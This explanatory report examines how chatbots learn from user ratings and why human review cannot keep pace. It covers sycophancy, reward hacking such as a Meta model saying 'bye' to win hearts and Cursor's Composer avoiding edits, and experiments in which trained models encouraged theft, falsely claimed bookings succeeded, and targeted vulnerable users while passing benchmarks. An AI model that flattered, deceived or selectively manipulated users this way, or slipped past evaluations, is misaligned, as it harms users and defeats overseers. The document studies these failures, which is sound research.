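# Human Oversight of Chatbots That Learn from User Feedback

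## How user feedback reaches a chatbot, and who checks it

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: public internet text, data from partner companies, and information from users, paid trainers and researchers.

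Users judge a chatbot's answers when they click a thumbs-up, or when they rephrase a question because the first answer missed the point. The developer can use these judgments to train the next version to produce more of what people liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals the company uses to teach its models.

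People sometimes like answers that are false or bad for them, so training on approval can push a model towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Sycophancy is one form of feedback gaming, which is learned behaviour that wins good ratings in ways the developer did not intend. Training on ratings will not correct a fault that users reward, so a person has to notice it.

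### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose: a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a signal that the developer reads from what users do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in the wording of users' next messages. They worked with five types: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the correction, and asking for something the answer left out. Other signals lie outside the text altogether. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, mention whether a user carries on with the conversation and whether he or she comes back the next day. (Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, also class as implicit the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Since a user has to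 press and hold the message to leave one, explicit is the better word.)

Explicit ratings are rare, with about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receiving a heart. Implicit feedback is more common, but estimates of its frequency vary. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to analyse WildChat, a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and people who shared their logs in return for free access. It found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, from WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but automated detection also misses much of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, with the better of two prompts, identified only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labelled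 as feedback in full conversations.

User feedback can reward the wrong behavior even when the developer interprets it correctly. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and that some praise it while trying to talk it out of its safety rules.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Two accounts together cover most of the path from a user's click to a new model: Han and colleagues' experiment on Meta AI, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT.

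When a user rates a chatbot's response, the company may collect the whole conversation along with the rating. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down, they give OpenAI permission to train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Business accounts are opted out by default. Anthropic keeps the entire rated conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

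**Filtering.** The developer then has to decide whose ratings to believe. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) examined feedback on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They estimated that about 30% of the people who talked to it were trying to trick it or sending it toxic messages. Sincere users' ratings were also unreliable. Paid crowdworkers reviewed a sample of the answers that users had marked as nonsensical and judged 53% of them good. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the crowdworkers' judgements with the users'. Han and colleagues had a different problem, because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones. They tried to filter out the examples that would teach a model never to refuse, but saw only marginal improvement and left the data largely as it was.

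**Reward.** Training needs a reward signal, a score for each answer, and users have rated almost none of the answers that a new model will write. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Given a conversation *x* and an answer *y*, theirs estimates

P(heart | *x*, *y*),

the probability that a user would leave a heart. They trained it on a million examples and raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%, since at the natural rate the model would have seen very few. It turned out to be good at recognising warmth and farewells, and poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A developer can also turn users' recorded reactions into reward signals without asking for any rating. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe this approach at Cursor, a maker of coding software,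 whose assistant Composer earns reward partly from what users do with its edits.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In Meta's version, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, over roughly 10,000 rounds, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Hearts were one of three objectives, and somebody at the company picks how much users' approval counts against the others. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on expert annotations, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3, and safety slipped in both cases.

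Before any user sees the candidate model, the developer tests it offline on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a separate group of safety evaluations can block a launch. Staff also try the model by hand. Meta's researchers also used their reward model as a test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once the version went live. This high correlation shows how well the company can forecast approval, but not whether the approval was deserved.

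In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares ratings and usage. In Meta's trial, each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but hearts were rare, so this was a rise from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers. The model had also learned to say "bye" more often. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data, and the share of answers containing it rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn, to users who had given no sign of leaving.

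This version performed best on the measure being tested. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the models' responses, and they concede that such inspection "is not scalable".

**Release.** If the results satisfy the people in charge, the new version replaces the old one for all users. OpenAI followed this sequence for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

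### Retraining in batches

Many users think chatbots learn from conversations faster than they actually do. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) draws on interviews with 18 people, some of whom mistook a chatbot's memory for continuous training, in which the model learns from each conversation as it happens. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants knew that companies train on chats and feared that things they had told the chatbot in confidence might appear in a stranger's session.

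Memory and training are separate mechanisms. A memory feature stores notes about one user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in the next conversation, without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights for all users, and most large chatbots are trained in batches. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A thumbs-down in the morning has no effect on the model that answers that afternoon, but a later version may learn from what someone types today, so the fear of leakage has some basis.

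The popular picture of a chatbot that learns as people talk to it comes partly from Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*), and *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Within 24 hours it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down. It is uncertain how much of this Tay had learned, because users had found that it would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me" (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). Meta's researchers had Tay in mind when they opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022 to learn from its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) promised "continual" learning, and a footnote explained that training would happen in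 successive large batches, with no online updates.

The interval between batches has since shrunk for some systems. Cursor can release a retrained Composer as often as every five hours, after automatic tests, though the model does not change in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI trained one component of GPT-5 continuously, the router that decides which of several models should answer, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The router learns from when users switch models, their preferences and the measured correctness of answers.

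Frequent model updates let developers correct faults quickly but leave less time for checks before release. Composer at one point began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward. With a slower cycle, a fault can pass into the next model before anyone has traced it. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit, which "crept in subtly", with bugs that show up in a failing test or a training metric. The cause was a reward signal in the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo reported that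 GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too. The case concerns reward signals in general more than user ratings, and the habit was harmless, but other unwanted habits may be harder to spot.

### Ratings and reports

A developer can use feedback on an answer in two ways. Ratings used as training data help to change the model without anyone having to read the conversation. Users can also send the developer a complaint about the chatbot's behaviour, called a user report, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

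Users cannot easily tell whether they are reporting a problem or supplying training data. Anthropic describes its thumbs buttons as a way to provide "a feedback report", and lists analysis, research and training among the uses. OpenAI may train on a user's conversation with customer support if the user has left training switched on. Someone who clicks thumbs down under a dangerous answer may well think they have alerted the company, when the click may only have added one training example to many others.

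Sycophancy in particular can earn good ratings without prompting reports. A person whom the chatbot has flattered into a bad decision sees nothing to complain about, so they send no report. If they rated the response at all, they probably clicked thumbs up, which reinforces the sycophancy.

### The people who might notice

Technology companies often promise "humans in the loop". *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, a 2025 Axios survey of the phrase, described who these humans are and where in the loop they sit as still "very much up for grabs". At a chatbot developer, the phrase could refer to several groups of people.

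Paid raters are the most numerous group in the published accounts. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* reports that OpenAI hired hundreds of people before ChatGPT's release to write example answers, score the chatbot's attempts and correct its mistakes. Contractors at some companies also rate real users' conversations. Raters see individual exchanges and a set of guidelines, so they can't easily judge whether the model flatters people more than it did a month earlier.

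Model-behaviour staff can recognise a change of tone and are in a better position to judge it. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which worked on personality and on reducing sycophancy, had roughly 14 researchers when the company merged it into the larger Post Training group in 2025 (TechBriefly, 2025). Experienced model designers at OpenAI also spend time using each candidate model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". However, these staff see changes of tone mainly in conversations they start themselves, and their evidence is an impression that has to be weighed against figures from an A/B test.

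Safety investigators read some real conversations. They often start with those flagged by a classifier (an automated sorting system), though a person may never read a flagged conversation. Anthropic uses conversations flagged for safety review to detect breaches of its usage policy and to train models for its Safeguards team. That policy governs what users may do with the chatbot, so it doesn't cover a model that has become too agreeable. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations likewise dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on suicide and health. There is also disagreement about where safety staff should sit within a company. When OpenAI moved its safety work inside its research organisation in 2026, it argued that safety would be part of decisions about a model from the start. Critics replied, as The Next Web reported,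 that a team reporting to research has less independence.

Customer support staff see individual complaints from users who are unhappy enough to write in. Without access to training records, they cannot connect a complaint to a particular reward signal.

Outside researchers are independent but lack data. Liu and colleagues had to use public logs of older models because they could not get logs of newer ones. Outsiders can question the current version of a chatbot at length, but they cannot see what it tells other users or which ratings were used to train it.

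Any of these people might come across a model that feedback has made worse. Which of them is responsible for noticing?

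## Why review does not keep up with use: the arithmetic and the theory

The staff who check a popular chatbot for harmful behaviour can read only a small fraction of what it writes. The four examples in this section are hypothetical and use invented round figures. The first three show how much volume matters for sampling, false alarms and queues. The fourth is about how developers combine reward signals, and it would hold even if a person read every conversation.

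### Sampling

Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and that staff read 10,000 conversations picked at random. If a fault has frequency *p* and the staff read *n* conversations, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* conversations are free of the fault. With these figures, the staff have a 9.5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 300,000 conversations. That would take one person sixteen years at 360 conversations a week, or nine an hour for 40 hours a week. If users hold a billion conversations a week, the fault would occur 10,000 times a week.

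A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. Statisticians use a "rule of three": after *n* cases without a fault, one can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, applies this rule to a detector that raised no false alarms in 80 legitimate cases. It reports a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8%, not zero. Similarly, 10,000 clean conversations are compatible with a fault rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 bad conversations in a week with a billion conversations.

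Tests before release have the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their partial solution relies on the fact that a query that draws a harmless answer on one try may draw a harmful one on another. They measure the small probability of a harmful answer for each test query and extrapolate from the highest values. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method is useful, but testers must already know which behaviour to look for, and their queries must resemble those of real users. It is also still difficult to produce examples of a rare fault on demand. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no training method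 from earlier work did better than a plain baseline, which samples answers until the behaviour appears and then trains a model on the answers that show it.

Sycophancy is also hard for reviewers to detect, because a single flattering answer looks like ordinary politeness and the problem is that such answers have become more frequent. If their share rises from 10% to 11%, staff would have to label about 15,000 conversations from each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, according to a standard calculation. They would also have to agree on what counts as flattery.

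### Base rates

A classifier can process every conversation, not just a sample. Suppose that of a billion conversations a week, 1 in 10,000 needs some action from the developer. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Needs action | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90,000 | 999,900 | 1,089,900 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 998,900,100 | 998,910,100 |

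Only about 8% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier is good, because harmless conversations are so much more common that a tiny error rate among them produces most of the flags. At 360 reviews per person per week, the developer needs about 3,000 reviewers to read the flags, and they will spend most of their time on false alarms.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI systems, gives the general formula. If π is the share of cases that are truly bad, Se the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and Sp the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, then the share of flags that are right is

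π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)).

The false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp, has the largest effect on how many reviewers are needed. If the developer could cut it tenfold without missing more real cases, 47% of flags would be right and about 530 reviewers would be enough. But a stricter threshold usually misses more real cases. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the same detector caught 26% of the bad sessions with a review budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. If a developer quotes a detection rate without the matching number of false alarms, readers can't work out how many reviewers it needs.

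### Queues

Suppose a smaller service receives 1,200 flags a day and has enough reviewers to read 1,000. The backlog grows by 200 a day. After 90 days it reaches 18,000, and a new flag waits 18 days if the reviewers take them in order. After a year the wait is 73 days. Hiring enough reviewers on day 90 to read 1,200 a day would stop the growth but leave the backlog at 18,000. With capacity for 1,300 a day, clearing it would take about six months.

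Reading the worst cases first removes the wait for those that the classifier recognises as severe. If 100 of the daily flags are urgent, reviewers can read all of them on the day they arrive. They can then read only 900 of the other 1,100, so the backlog still grows by 200 a day and now consists entirely of the cases the classifier scored lowest. A serious case with a low score may never be read. Sycophantic conversations would also tend to go unread, because each one looks minor and only the pattern is serious.

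Social media companies have worked on this problem for longer than chatbot developers. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has two authors at Meta, describes three rules that platforms use to order posts for human review: by the probability that a post breaks the rules, or by that probability times either its recent views or the views it is likely to gain. In one example, a text post and a video arrive in each period and reviewers have time for one. The two rules based on views always pick the video, and the text posts pile up. Reviewers do better if they wait a period before choosing videos and review only the ones that are spreading. In simulations with the view histories of real YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities, a rule built on this idea saved 11% to 20% of reviewer hours.

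That saving may not carry over to chatbots. A harmful post does more damage with each new viewer, so a platform can watch the harm grow and step in. A chatbot's answer often has one reader, who may act on it within minutes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should consider both the risk of a case and whether stepping in can still change anything. On its benchmark, however, ranking cases by both factors led to nearly the same exposure to wrong answers as ranking by risk alone when reviewers could check a fifth of the cases.

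Two features of such systems make the queue worse than a simple calculation would show. First, reviewers have other work. *QUEST* (2021), Facebook's account of how it simulates its review queues, describes dividing their time between enforcing the rules and labelling posts to train classifiers. Second, reviewers see only what the classifier passes to them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, treat this as a learning problem because the reviewers' verdicts also train the classifier. If the classifier never flags a type of case, reviewers give no verdicts on it, so the classifier gets no correction when it is wrong about that type.

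### Combined rewards

The last hypothetical example needs only two answers. A developer scores each answer on a main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, and adds *w* times a prediction of how much the user will like it. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on liking. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are

honest: 0.8 + 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

and they are equal at *w* = 0.5. Below that weight the honest answer wins, and above it the flattering one does. (If the developer makes the two weights add up to 1, the balance tips at one third.) The main reward prefers honesty throughout, and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

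The two answers' total rewards are close near the tipping point, but training can turn a small difference into a large one. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the model starts by giving each answer half the time. At *w* = 0.6, the flattering answer's total reward is only 0.04 higher, yet its share rises to 60% when β is 10, 88% when β is 50 and 98% when β is 100. At *w* = 0.4, the honest answer leads by the same margin, and the flattering answer's share falls to 40%, 12% and 2% at the same values of β.

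### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". User ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Among the answers a model already gives, those that users like may well be better on average. But training then searches for whatever scores highest, and the highest scores can come from answers whose ratings don't reflect their quality.

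*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) presents a numerical example. A model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature on which the odd answer scores highly, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because the odd answer is rare, a check against the model's current output would show that the reward tracks quality. But hard optimisation favours the odd answer, which has the highest reward and is the worst of the three. A developer can therefore validate a reward signal on real data and still end up training the model to give worse answers.

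Researchers call it over-optimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount, Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. True reward at first rose with the square root of *K*, the distance between the trained model and the original, and then declined. Aouad and colleagues ask how far more feedback postpones the decline. In their model, with *M* comparisons between answers, the gain in true reward can be no more than about

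σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers and *p* is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes log(*pM*), further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted shape closely.

The ceiling depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding data raises it slowly. Taking *p* as 1 for simplicity, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises it by about 22%. This is the favourable case, in which feedback is noisy but points towards the better answer on average. If users systematically prefer flattery, a billion ratings will make the reward model fit that preference more closely.

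Over-optimisation is not inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that it depends largely on extreme values. Hard optimisation keeps helping if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error in the measure. But if some answers can score extremely high for bad reasons, the link between score and quality weakens and may reverse. Earlier proofs assumed that the error is independent of quality, but Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this broad picture does not require that assumption. A developer cannot tell in advance from these results which case its own ratings fall into.

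### When preference training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this kind of analysis to agreement with false beliefs. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's preferences between answers. They consider prompts in which the user has signalled a mistaken view, and let *A* be 1 if the answer endorses it and 0 if it does not. Their central theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement exactly:

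change = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The covariance is over the answers that the model would have given before training, and *Z* is a positive constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average exponential weight than correcting ones. Under light optimisation, this happens if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

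The change also depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with a given falsehood, training has very little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the tilt in the reward back to the people who compared the answers. The tilt depends on how strongly these people favour agreement when one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. The reward may not favour agreement even if agreement wins most comparisons, because a few overwhelming wins for correction can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

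They also tested how often rewards tilt towards agreement. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. These results are good support for the mechanism, though the proofs assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, which no developer has.

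Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people may favour an answer because it matches what they already believe. This bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when a separate rater does. They do not test this. A user who clicks thumbs up is always judging an answer to their own prompt, so if the conjecture is right, replacing paid raters with users makes sycophancy worse even when both groups are equally sincere.

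Other studies have also found this bias in people's preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 17 models, in which training on preferences increased sycophancy, while larger scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. However, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic.

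In theory, a developer can keep agreement at its level before training by subtracting a just-large-enough penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with *w* = 0.6, a penalty of 0.04 on the flattering answer would be enough. In practice, the developer needs a detector that can tell endorsement from tact, and the model will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as readily as it learns to exploit the ratings.

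### Who leaves feedback

The few users who leave ratings are unusual, although this section has so far treated their ratings as representative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial system in which 34% of answers were satisfactory according to the raw ratings, compared with 83% after correction. A gap of that size appears if dissatisfied users are nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

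A developer cannot correct this from the ratings alone. Few thumbs-ups on a topic may mean that the answers are poor, or that they are fine but satisfied users rarely click. In simulations, Morandi and Viswanathan's estimates of the true quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points when their statistical models included rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and by 22 to 33 points without it.

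Here the bias makes the system look worse than it is, which may be the safer direction. Meta's hearts record only approval, so there the bias makes the system look better. Even a perfect correction would recover only what all users would have said if asked, and they might rate a sycophantic model very highly.

### Harms that the rating cannot contain

People rate an answer at the end of a conversation, before they see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) models a user's rating as a reflection of the outcome they expect, which the chatbot's answer has helped to shape. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving outcomes or by making users more optimistic about them. In simulated shopping conversations, where language models played the customers, ordinary preference training steadily raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell below zero.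 One trained model assured a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did.

Liang and colleagues propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so false optimism no longer raises the rating. This helps with purchases, where the outcome is clear fairly soon, but the effect of two years of confident bad advice on someone's marriage is harder to simulate.

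Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list reasons why feedback goes wrong, including that users can't see everything a chatbot does and that some deliberately reward harmful behaviour. They also found that a model can learn to behave badly only with the small minority of users who reward it for doing so. This is the sampling problem again, since most randomly chosen conversations will then look fine.

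Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. Suppose a man asks whether he is right to cut off his brother, and the chatbot, having heard only his side, warmly agrees. The man may stay pleased with the answer, while his brother never sees the exchange and cannot rate it. Even if the man rated it years later, knowing everything that had happened to him since, his rating would not account for the harm to his brother.

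### Whether automated review removes the limit

Much of the arithmetic above assumes that people do the reading. A developer could object that language models now read quickly and cheaply, so the number of human reviewers no longer matters. This is a reasonable objection, but it is stronger for some of the four problems than for others.

Automated review helps most with sampling. A model can read 300,000 conversations, or all of them, and a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 will be among them. The difficulty is then recognizing the fault, because someone has to tell the automated reviewer what to look for, and a new kind of fault is by definition one that nobody has described. Reading everything also brings back the base-rate problem, because an automated reviewer raises false alarms like any other classifier.

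A second automated check can remove many of the false alarms. In the hypothetical week with 1.09 million flags, suppose that it discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. About 135,000 flags remain, 63% of them right, and a team of fewer than 400 people can read them. Results in another field suggest that such rates are possible. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that combining language models with conventional program analysis eliminated 94% to 98% of false alarms about bugs in industrial software while keeping most of the real bugs. But software has definite behaviour that a tool can analyse, whereas deciding whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion or merely responded sympathetically takes judgement. The second check also helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

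Recent evidence on that point is discouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten automated judges, built from five open models, which of two answers was better. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which here gives about 3.5. Stronger models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. By the formula they were worth 1.4 judges. On a set of comparisons about safety their average accuracy was only 71%, and they were no more independent. Adding weaker open models increased the independent evidence, though on the general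 benchmark the three strong models alone still gave the most accurate majority vote.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both made largely the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other helped little. If the second check in the hypothetical example removes only half of the false alarms because it shares many of the first check's errors, the developer still needs about 1,600 reviewers.

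Queues are an easier problem. If 1,200 flags arrive each day and reviewers can handle 1,000, an automated check has to discard only one flag in six to stop the backlog growing, which even a mediocre check could do. But nobody reads the flags it discards, and people must still decide what to do about the remaining cases, which will be the hard ones.

Automated review helps least with the problem of combined rewards, which a shortage of reviewers did not cause. Automated judges could do the detection that an agreement penalty requires, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. But judges can miss the value of users' feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models that received this feedback resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it,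 yet automated judges frequently preferred the versions made without it. A developer that replaces users with judges may therefore lose real corrections along with the flattery. Somebody also still has to choose how much users' approval counts, and a few people can choose badly however many conversations the company's software reads.

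## Experiments on training with user feedback

Training on users' approval can, in theory, make a chatbot worse, and Williams and colleagues tested whether, and how badly, it does so in practice. Most of their results, first posted in November 2024, concern Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Commercial chatbots now run on far stronger models, so the results are better evidence of what this kind of training can do than of how often it happens today.

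### Simulated users

Training a possibly manipulative chatbot on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the users in four settings. This model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and had the new version hold fresh conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

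| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to go on drinking, gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

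The original model behaved well except for some lapses in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it learned the harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for more cards. The trained model called the plan clever, advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice, and assured her that she was "just borrowing against" her future winnings.

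Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and simulated users who follow the harmful advice have a good experience, which puts them in a better mood for the next rating. The aim was to find out whether manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, so it is enough that such situations sometimes occur.

### Targeting vulnerable users

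In the runs described so far, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This is least realistic for therapy, since many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their habit, and the others did not. The chatbot also received background notes on each user, much like those a memory feature supplies. The notes on vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

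The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in vulnerable users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if that share were smaller.

The word "gullible" seems to make it easy to target vulnerable users, so the researchers also tested other cues, with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the groups differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to misbehave with the red group faster than it had learned to exploit the gullible one. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages and the model had no notes on them, so it could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with the others, which shows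 that a model unsure of whom it is talking to can harm people who would never have rewarded it.

Targeting makes random sampling much less useful. The 2% refers to users in the therapy setting, but a real chatbot also handles recipes, homework and code. Suppose that 1% of all conversations resemble therapy and that the model misbehaves in 2% of those. Then one conversation in 5,000 is harmful. Staff who read 1,000 random conversations would have an 18% chance of finding one, and would need to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance. When they find one, it will look like an isolated lapse, because the model gave good advice to dozens of other people with the same problem.

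If the staff knew to read only therapy-like conversations, reading 100 would give them an 87% chance of finding a case. Targeting is therefore a much smaller obstacle for reviewers who know where to look. But the experiment with favourite colours suggests that the targeted users may have nothing obvious in common.

Tests with fixed questions can do even worse than sampling, because they may not contain the cue. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even the models that had learned from uniformly vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored no differently from the original. The researchers conclude that someone has to inspect answers to prompts like those the model saw in training. Only the developer can do that, so an outside tester who runs standard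 benchmarks could conclude that such a model is safe.

### Safety training and filters

Developers commonly mix safety examples into later training so that a model keeps behaving safely. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets of good and bad answers. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. The mixture did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have believed that the safety training had worked.

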